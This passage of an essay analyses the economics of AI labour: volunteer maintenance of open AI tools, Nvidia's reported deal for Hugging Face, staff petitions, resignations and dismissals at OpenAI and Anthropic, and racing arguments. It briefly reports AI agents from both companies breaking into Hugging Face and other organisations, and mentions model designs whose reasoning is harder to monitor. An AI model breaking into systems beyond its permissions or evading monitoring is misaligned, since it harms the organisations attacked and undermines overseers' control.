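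The interviewees knew that data mattered, but building models brought publications and promotion, while collecting and checking data was slow and brought little recognition. Some relied on nurses or other field staff to record data on top of their usual duties, often without extra pay, and then complained about the quality. The nurses had no particular reason to care whether the model worked. The sample wasn't random, so the 92 per cent can't be applied to AI projects in general, but the explanation closely matches Lerner and Tirole's theory of which work programmers avoid.

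Conferences have since given data work more prestige. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, so researchers can now build a career partly on making them. However, they still get much more credit for publishing a dataset than for correcting it three years later.

Two later studies found that documentation was still patchy. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) examined the descriptions of 7,433 datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. People may document a dataset better when others use it, or good documentation may attract users. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found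 that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent of them. A careful company may be unable to use such a dataset because it can't tell whether it has permission.

### Three AI tools

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to make an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. Within a year they had released the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text, and several language models. In a retrospective published after that first year, the group described itself as an informal collection of hobbyists with no plan to become an institution. Google's research programme gave it computing time, and the cloud company CoreWeave later supplied the chips for a larger model. CoreWeave sells computing power, so it had a commercial reason to want good models that anyone could run.

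People probably joined EleutherAI because they enjoyed the work and shared a belief in openness, but the work also made some of them well known. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, left to start an AI safety company, and another founder, Leo Gao, joined OpenAI. Signalling theory predicts such departures, which are a problem for a group that depends on its best-known members. In 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit with paid staff, supported by donors including Hugging Face and Stability AI.

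EleutherAI also faced legal trouble because the Pile included Books3, a collection of about 190,000 pirated books. A Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 taken down in 2023. EleutherAI and its partners later released a replacement for the Pile made from public-domain and openly licensed text. By then, companies had published open models far better than anything volunteers could afford to train, and the group had turned more towards interpretability and evaluation. Its Evaluation Harness, a program for running many standard tests on language models, may have stayed useful longer than its models. The program needs constant maintenance because small differences in how a question is presented can change a model's score.

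TransformerLens is a library for inspecting the internal calculations of language models. Neel Nanda wrote in its documentation that he created it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because the open-source tools available to him as an independent researcher were frustrating. In Lakhani and Wolf's terms, his motive was the need for the software. He later joined Google DeepMind, and Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher with charitable funding, took over maintenance. Bloom later handed it over to Bryce Meyer.

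Demand for the library continued partly because ARENA, a popular free course in AI safety engineering, uses it to teach students. But the library's original design required someone to adapt each new family of models by hand, so the work grew as companies released more models. NNsight, a rival library from a group at Northeastern University, avoids much of this work. The university also received a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation for a national service to help researchers study large models. A few successive maintainers can keep a library useful for years, but they can't match that budget.

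The UK's AI Security Institute released the code for Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models, in May 2024. The licence lets anyone use it, even commercially. J.J. Allaire, who had founded the company behind the statistical program RStudio, led the development, and taxpayers funded it. The institute needs Inspect for its own testing, so it has a reason to maintain the software even without thanks from outsiders.

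Releasing Inspect also made it easier for other organisations to run and compare the same tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had built its own system but chose to switch to Inspect. Anthropic built Petri, its open-source tool for probing models' behaviour, on Inspect. Outsiders add tests to a shared collection, although someone then has to maintain each one. The main threat to Inspect is political. In 2025 the government changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute and narrowed its focus, and another government could cut its budget. The licence would let others continue developing the code, but they would have to pay the staff themselves.

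### Companies that give tools away

A company can profit from free software if it sells something that people use with it. According to Lerner and Tirole, a company should release its code when the extra profit on the other product exceeds what it could have earned from the code. They gave the example of Intel, whose chips would become more profitable if the free operating system Linux replaced Windows, because customers would spend less on software. A company that is already losing in a market gives up little by releasing its code, since the code isn't earning much. Future employees also learn to use free tools at universities. Yet rivals benefit too, so each company has a reason to leave the expense to the others unless they form a consortium.

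An AI company may release a safety test partly because it hopes others, including regulators, will adopt it as the standard. The test may still be useful, and because the code is open, outsiders can check whether it is too easy.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face follows the same logic on a much larger scale. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, many uploaded by people who receive nothing for it. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion. Fortune (2026) had already explained that wider use of open models makes Nvidia less dependent on a few large customers. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are developing their own chips, whereas people who download open models usually run them on Nvidia's.

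Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company approached Nvidia because it needed more resources, and he hopes to increase its users from 18 million to 100 million. He also said the deal would spread power in AI more widely by strengthening the alternatives to closed models. He may well believe this, but he also has a large financial interest in believing it. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia is spending $12.9bn on Hugging Face* reports that about $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to keeping employees. The reported terms include nothing for the volunteers whose models and datasets make the site worth visiting.

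Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. But The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a worry that models on the site could still be set up to run fastest on Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia will also learn which models and datasets are becoming popular, as Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out, and its rivals won't have that information.

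An analyst quoted by CIO Dive thought that Nvidia would benefit from keeping the community as open as possible, much as Microsoft did after buying GitHub. Some programmers left GitHub in protest when Microsoft bought it in 2018, but its membership grew from about 28 million to over 100 million over the next five years. GitHub also used public code from the site to train Copilot, a paid programming assistant, and some programmers who had written such code sued. Most volunteers will evidently tolerate a new owner, but some object when it uses their work to make a paid product.

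Lerner and Tirole report that after Netscape opened part of its browser code in 1998, outside developers made only about two dozen contributions in the project's early period. They suggest that volunteers doubted the company's commitment, partly because it had at first insisted on the right to reuse their work in its own commercial products.

Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, found that the arrangements that lasted usually gave the users a say in the rules. Apache has a similar arrangement, in which a significant change needs three votes in favour and no vetoes from a governing group whose members mostly earned their places by contributing. Hugging Face's volunteers have no such vote and had no say in the sale. They can copy openly licensed models to another site, but moving the 18 million users would be hard.

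So far the deal has changed little for volunteers, because it hasn't closed. The companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face AI* (2026) relays a report that the US Justice Department has been asking how the deal would affect Nvidia's competitors. Jensen Huang, who made Nvidia's promises of openness, resigned as its chief executive in November, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Delangue responded that Hugging Face would fight for open-source AI "harder than ever".

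People who use Hugging Face because it is convenient will probably stay as long as it works well. Those who contribute out of obligation to a community have more reason to reconsider, because they may now feel they are working for Nvidia's shareholders. If they leave, the number of models on the site may hardly change, so a better indication would be whether volunteers still answer questions, correct old datasets, and make their tools work on other companies' chips.

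## How staff convictions reach company policy

Volunteers had no say when Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to Nvidia. The researchers who train frontier models have more influence over their employers, because few other people can do their jobs. If enough of them would leave over a decision, even leaders who care only about profit have a reason to reconsider it.

### What an objection costs a company

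Suppose a new policy would earn a company *G*, but *n* researchers would rather leave than accept it. The company can replace each of them at a cost of *r*, or persuade each to stay at a cost of *c*. It will do whichever is cheaper, so if it cares only about profit, it drops the policy when

*n* × min(*r*, *c*) > *G*

Suppose a policy would earn a company $300 million, but 40 of its researchers object. The company would drop it if each objector cost more than $7.5 million. If replacing a researcher would cost $10 million in pay and delays, and none would stay for less than that, the objections would cost the company $400 million, so it would drop the policy. If each would stay for an extra $2 million, it would pay them $80 million and go ahead. It would also go ahead if the objectors were 40 data labellers with equally strong convictions, because it could replace them cheaply.

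Unvested shares can weaken a researcher's bargaining position. If she would forfeit $20 million by leaving, she will probably stay even if she would give up $5 million to stop a policy she opposes. Her objection then doesn't hurt the company unless she works less hard or complains in public. But *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that elite researchers have favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to speak online, which makes them harder to ignore. The bidding war of 2025, including Meta's offers, also made them more expensive to replace. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

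A single objector hardly matters in this example, since she can cost the company at most $10 million and the policy earns $300 million. Researchers therefore have the most influence when their leaders know that many of them object to the same thing. An open letter can show this and reassure hesitant colleagues that they wouldn't be alone, but it doesn't show how much any signer would give up.

### Principles that attract researchers

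If scarce researchers have this influence, the companies that need them most should make more of the promises those researchers like. Ahmed and Jia (2024) tested this prediction in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*. They listed 8,734 firms that held an AI patent or had placed at least five AI job advertisements in 2019. Six research assistants searched the web for each firm's responsible-AI principles, which are public commitments on issues such as privacy and fairness, and found them for only 125 firms.

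Ahmed and Jia measured demand for AI scientists by counting each firm's advertisements for AI jobs that required a doctorate. They allowed for the firm's industry, size, revenue, research spending and patents. Each additional unit of demand was associated with 22 per cent higher odds that a firm had principles. Demand for deep-learning specialists, who were especially scarce, had almost the same association, but demand for other AI scientists had no clear link with principles. AI patents didn't predict principles either. Ahmed and Jia conclude that the bargaining power of scarce scientists matters, and not just a firm's involvement in AI.

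Scientists may have picked up their convictions at universities, where most research on responsible AI takes place. Firms that published more papers with university researchers were more likely to have principles. So were firms that hired from computer science departments with a strong record in responsible AI, though the hiring result was only marginally significant.

The study is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that scientists caused firms to adopt principles. The regressions cover only 496 of the firms. A firm that hires many scientists may also get more attention from journalists and regulators, which is another reason to publish principles. It may also learn about the risks sooner because it does more research. Ahmed and Jia say demand for deep-learning scientists still mattered when they controlled for research output, but none of the regressions in their tables includes both measures.

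The size of the effect is also unclear. Ahmed and Jia describe their measure of demand as a logarithm, but its highest value is 17.1, which would mean one firm had placed about 27 million advertisements. Even if the reported figure is correct, the effect is modest. About 4.7 per cent of the roughly 1,800 firms in their summary statistics had principles, and 22 per cent higher odds would raise that to 5.6 per cent.

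Ahmed and Jia counted published principles but did not test whether firms behaved differently after publishing them. The principles were very similar, so a firm could have copied another firm's. Google's principles did have some effect. Google adopted them in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and cited them that October when it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. But it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Employees can use principles to hold their company to account, but the company can rewrite them when it has less to fear from its staff.

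### Signatures and sacrifices

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,386. They risked little by signing, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. Signing may even have helped their employers, since a company that would slow down only alongside its rivals benefits when its staff ask the government to slow everyone down.

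The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 was riskier to sign. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff criticise them openly and to protect those who reported risks. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Of the seven signers who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company.

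One of the seven, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already risked far more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who raise concerns, reports in *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* that he stood to lose about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

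Kokotajlo's refusal is an unusually clear costly signal, because he could have protected the money by signing and keeping quiet. After the press reported the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the threat, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that when he refused. AIWI credits his case with influencing California's protections for AI whistleblowers, but says the direct link is unknown.

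The consequences of speaking up vary widely among AIWI's other cases. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but he remained unemployed. Shane Jones complained publicly about violent and sexualised pictures from Microsoft's image generator and still worked at Microsoft when AIWI last updated its list in March 2026.

### Why people resigned in 2026

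People usually give up more by resigning than by signing a statement, but they resign for different reasons. Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what people had confided to the chatbot. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left the same week and was thinking of studying poetry. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only from AI, and that he had seen how hard it was to act according to one's values.

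Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build the technology before someone less careful did. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which is evidence that he was sincere.

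Later that month, David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety systems team, resigned and criticised the company in The Atlantic. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), he said its "unimpeded optimism" made things dangerous.

These four people wouldn't all have stayed for the same policy change. OpenAI might have kept Hitzig by giving up advertisements, but that wouldn't have addressed Coxon's objection to the race. Sharma may have wanted to change his life as much as his employer. Adding up resignations therefore exaggerates the pressure on any one policy.

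A resignation can have more influence if colleagues support it. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly endorsed some of Coxon's claims, so the company couldn't dismiss them as the complaints of one unhappy employee. Amodei published his call to slow the industry down five days after Coxon's announcement. The timing suggests the announcement had some influence, but the break-ins by AI agents had already given him a strong reason to write it.

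### When OpenAI's staff took Altman's side

In November 2023, OpenAI staff used the same bargaining power differently, to oppose their board. The non-profit board had dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned, and most of the directors left.

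Money is an obvious explanation for the staff's threat to leave. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, and Altman's dismissal endangered the sale. The threat was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had publicly offered to match their pay. But OpenAI had about doubled its staff that year, so many signers probably hadn't been there long enough to have many shares to sell.

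Those newer employees might have signed out of loyalty. Many staff posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman was popular. The signatures also put pressure on those who hadn't signed, since refusing would have been much harder after 600 colleagues had signed than after 100. Business Insider later reported that some employees felt pushed to sign and that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft.

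Staff could also have signed to protect OpenAI's mission. The board never explained its decision in any detail, and the signers accused it of undermining the company's work. According to their letter, the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Even an employee who trusted the board's judgement might have signed once most of her colleagues had, because if they all moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same research without a non-profit board to restrain them.

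Because almost everyone signed, we can't use the signatures to tell these motives apart. The signers' later actions are more informative. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman but then signed the letter. Jan Leike, who led safety research with him, also called on the board to resign. Both left six months later. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to products, so at least some of the people who wanted Altman back cared enough about safety to leave over it.

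The share sale probably made it much easier for staff to agree with one another, whatever else they felt. A dispute in which safety required them to give up the money would have tested their convictions better. The episode also shows a weakness in relying on a board to protect a mission, because employees who can defend the mission against executives can also side with the executives against the board to protect their own shares.

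### What staff pressure achieved

By October 2026, OpenAI researchers had told Axios that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington. Employees had also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

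An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, that the company's positions depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Sources close to the companies said executives were responding to a political backlash and preferred to shape regulation, since some looked inevitable. The late support for the California bill fits the sources' explanation at least as well as it fits the researchers'. A company persuaded of the need for audits would have had reason to say so earlier, when its support could have made more difference.

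The evidence is better in the case of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and had planned to give another $25 million. Some researchers openly criticised the group. Brockman then told staff he had no plans to make the second gift, as reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In his message, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he complained that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

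Brockman's words are direct evidence that the staff's reaction mattered, though he was also telling staff what many of them wanted to hear. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, credited progressives in his party, who had been campaigning to make the group's money a political liability. Pressure from both staff and progressives could have contributed.

Leading the Future kept the first $25 million. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that the group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI said the Brockmans had given the money in a personal capacity. Staff had therefore stopped a donation that the company didn't need for its business, but hadn't reversed the earlier one, which was already influencing elections.

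### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

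The three disputed the company's explanation. Korbak said the only reason he was given, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni attributed the dismissals to the three putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

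Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had received access to for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department failed to do so, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she told the executive within minutes. In the same open letter, the three denied being the source of a news report about new AI designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and said the report had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

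OpenAI replied that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It also told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

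Outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak had earlier written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, which supports the company's claim that it tolerated criticism. But a company may tolerate public criticism and still object to staff working closely with an investigator who could find something embarrassing. The researchers also had a strong interest in denying misconduct, as OpenAI had in alleging it. Safety researchers with their experience are expensive to replace, so the company's leaders presumably thought that keeping them would do more harm than losing them, through leaked secrets or lost control.

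The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Suppose a researcher values discussing a problem with an outside evaluator at 5 points and keeping her job at 200. If she sees a 2 per cent chance of being dismissed for the discussion, her expected loss is 4 points, so she goes ahead. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 5 per cent, her expected loss is 10 points and she keeps quiet. A clear rule about what she may share would let her avoid most of the risk. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for such a rule in a letter that ended with the slogan staff had used to support Altman in 2023.

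They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards. Apollo planned to send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

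The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms fall short of the ongoing, employee-level access Altman promised in September. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called them unacceptable. Still, the terms give outsiders far more access than a company worried only about embarrassment would choose to give. Staff had some influence over this, but so did Anthropic's earlier promise and the White House accord, which OpenAI said the agreements were meant to fulfil.

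Staff have had less influence over whether their companies build more powerful models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe the debate in late November. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. They feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost and had delayed some training to improve security.

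One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies that build them. Customers and independent researchers would then have fewer chances to discover problems, and the public would depend more on employees being willing to report them.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who sign letters or resign aren't a representative sample of AI company staff. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes Wang's guess that the 1,386 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were 8 to 10 per cent of employees at frontier companies. The rest may have disagreed, never seen the petition, or agreed but preferred not to sign. The signatures show that many employees wanted AI development to slow down, but not whether most did.

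Resignations are even more selective. An employee is more likely to leave if she has savings and other job offers, and less likely if her visa depends on her employer. Someone with the same worries may stay because she thinks she can do more good inside. Departures also change the mix of views among the remaining staff. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about its direction and half of those 30 leave. The worried share of the remaining researchers falls to 18 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had left.

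Whistleblower cases make speaking up look more effective than it is. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six of which name the people involved. It reports that all six led to some change at the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as a change. Warnings that achieve nothing are also less likely to become known. AIWI says that insiders usually try internal channels first, and its summaries record this for four of these six cases.

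The other 16 cases involve people who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. OpenAI may have more problems than its rivals, but it may also have more employees willing to talk or more reporters asking them to. In one case, insiders said the company had cut its safety tests of new models from months to days. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

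Anonymity gives staff who leak only limited protection. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that could compare internal messages and documents with news stories based on leaks, to work out who had seen the leaked information. Staff who know about such a tool have more reason to keep quiet, so a fall in leaks wouldn't necessarily mean they were less worried.

A survey of a random sample of staff would be much better evidence, provided they trusted it to keep their answers confidential. AIWI has surveyed AI company staff but doesn't appear to have published the results.

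### Bargaining together

Some employees want to use their bargaining power more deliberately. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues for organising, which a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports. American labour law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union. Many safety demands, such as those about whistleblower protection or the size of a safety team, also concern working conditions. For other demands, staff would have to rely on being hard to replace.

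An organisation could also help reduce racing between companies. Suppose OpenAI's leaders wanted to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, because they expected Anthropic to build one first. Staff at both companies could agree to strike if either went ahead. Each company would then have less reason to fear falling behind the other. Astral Codex Ten concedes that some versions of this plan might be illegal and that a company outside the agreement, such as Meta, could still build the model.

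American labour law doesn't give striking supervisors the same protection as other employees, so a strike could leave out many senior researchers, whom companies would find hardest to replace. Strikers would also risk the value of their own shares. A petition that both employers endorse is therefore a poor guide to how many people would join a strike.

Researchers may not keep their bargaining power for long. Astral Codex Ten urges them to act soon because AI could begin to make them obsolete as early as next year. If automation cut the cost of replacing a researcher from $10 million to $1 million, losing the 40 objectors in the earlier example would cost their company only $40 million, and it would take more than 300 objectors to stop the policy.

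## Why people who fear advanced AI still build it

Some of the people most frightened of AI hold senior jobs at the companies building it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, two colleagues who were staying said he was right about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he thought present models carried little risk but worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which might emerge once AI systems can improve themselves. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

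Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought developers carried on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they were racing against less responsible rivals. He stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

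Hubinger's estimate is not unusual. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that critics suspect such warnings are meant to raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Staff's private behavior doesn't fit this explanation well. Some early Anthropic employees looked into buying remote land as a refuge, according to ynet's *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים*, an Israeli report that relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Looking at land takes little commitment, but people don't do it to impress investors. Coxon also said that executives expressed more fear in private than to the press.

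### What researchers say off the record

The journalist Jasmine Sun has asked researchers at frontier companies about their hopes and fears in hour-long, off-the-record interviews. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she asks them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea, and they didn't expect many jobs to be left.

Some of them built AI anyway because they were hopeful about what it would do for humanity, and some because they thought it was coming whatever they did. Others wanted to secure their own future in case AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people who can no longer earn a living because it does their work. This last fear can lead a selfish person to build a technology she dislikes, because if AI will take her job in five years whether or not she helps, she has a reason to own shares in an AI company by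 then.

Sun also met influential people who didn't mind whether humans stayed in control, or would have preferred AI to take over. One worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the companies, and some of these remarks came from casual conversations. She doesn't give numbers for any of the motives, and nobody can check interviews like these, although people have less reason to pose in them.

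People with these motives would react differently to a proposed slowdown. A researcher who hopes AI will cure diseases should accept a delay that makes a good outcome more likely. One who thinks the technology is inevitable would first need convincing that a slowdown could work. Someone building up savings before the jobs disappear might welcome more time, unless the delay lowered the value of her shares. A person who wants AI to take over has little reason to agree to a slowdown.

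It is also acceptable to talk about fearing AI at frontier companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those working at frontier companies said that colleagues discussed the subject regularly, and one was impressed that leaders raised it themselves. By contrast, one student said that anyone who brought it up at a university risked looking like a crackpot.

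Several participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the frontier companies. People have to expect AI to become extremely powerful before they can be very excited or very frightened by it, so this self-selection alone would bring many frightened people into these companies. It may also partly explain why senior staff are more worried, since many of them joined when only believers would. The interviews may overstate how common the worry is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through referrals and contacts from MATS.

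A company may keep building advanced AI for different reasons than its researchers do. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

### How "doomer" became an insult

People who want to slow AI down also risk looking foolish. According to Sun, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, suggesting a passive pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. Founding a disruptive company, by contrast, earns admiration, and some founders advertise how disruptive they are. Mechanize says it will automate all human labour, and Cluely, which makes an AI assistant, told customers to "cheat on everything".

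Sun thinks the label has its greatest effect on what talented young people decide to work on. In Akerlof and Kranton's terms, it makes caution a threat to the identity of anyone who wants to see herself as a builder. A young engineer could be just as afraid of AI as Hubinger and still choose capabilities work, because her friends would think less of her for choosing anything else. Sun adds that opponents of regulation have used the label very effectively in Washington.

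Technical safety research seems to have suffered less, which Sun attributes partly to warnings from pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton. The roughly twentyfold rise in applications to MATS supports her view. The label may therefore discourage people less from doing safety research than from saying that AI development should slow down. An engineer who fears advanced AI can avoid the label by doing safety research at a company that is still racing to build it.

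### The argument for leading

Staff who fear AI usually justify building it by arguing that someone will build it anyway, so careful people should do it first. Sun, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, says Dario Amodei is convinced that humanity's survival depends on his company building advanced AI before less responsible competitors do. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing down would be good but could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up".

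Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 10 per cent if a careful one does. A researcher who joins the careful company and raises its chance of leading by one percentage point cuts the risk by

0.01 × (20 − 10) = 0.1 percentage points

If an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average, so a conscientious person who expects to have that effect might take a job building advanced AI.

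Her work may also speed up the whole race, leaving less time to make AI safe. Joining reduces the risk only if this speedup raises it by less than 0.1 points. If each lost month of preparation adds 1 point, bringing powerful AI forward by three days would cancel the benefit of her joining. One person would rarely change a company's chances by a full point. But if her influence is a hundred times smaller, she probably adds much less speed too, so the decision depends on the ratio of her influence to the speed she adds.

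The argument also depends on how much safer the careful company is. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson asks why an explosion in AI's abilities would be any safer if it started at Anthropic. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the careful company's risk might be 19 per cent rather than 10, and the researcher's contribution would shrink from 0.1 percentage points to 0.01. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, admits that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which counts against the argument.

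Olson goes too far in calling the company's reasoning circular and unfalsifiable. The example shows that it would be weakened by evidence that careful companies are hardly safer than careless ones or that their work greatly speeds up the race. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence that careful companies are hardly safer, because Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke into other organisations.

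A careful company could still make a large difference if it used its lead to slow down at the dangerous moment. Zarkesh (2026), who worked at Anthropic for almost two years, is doubtful in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind, but he credits it with delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

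"Someone will build it anyway" can also mean that a researcher doesn't speed up AI development, because someone else would take her place. But companies would be unlikely to pay elite researchers so much if losing one didn't slow them down. The claim that AI is unstoppable is also partly self-fulfilling when the people repeating it are the few who could build it.

Amodei's other defence is a "race to the top", in which the leader's safety techniques spread to its rivals. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes it in *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, an article on Zarkesh's letter. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent if the careful company leads and 20 per cent if the careless one does, and each is equally likely to lead. The overall risk is then 15 per cent. If the careful company's techniques cut the careless company's risk to 17 per cent, the overall risk falls by 1.5 points to 13.5 per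 cent, a far larger gain than the researcher's 0.1. But the gap between the companies also shrinks, from 10 points to 7. The better the race to the top works, the less it matters who leads, and the weaker the case for adding speed.

### When everyone reasons this way

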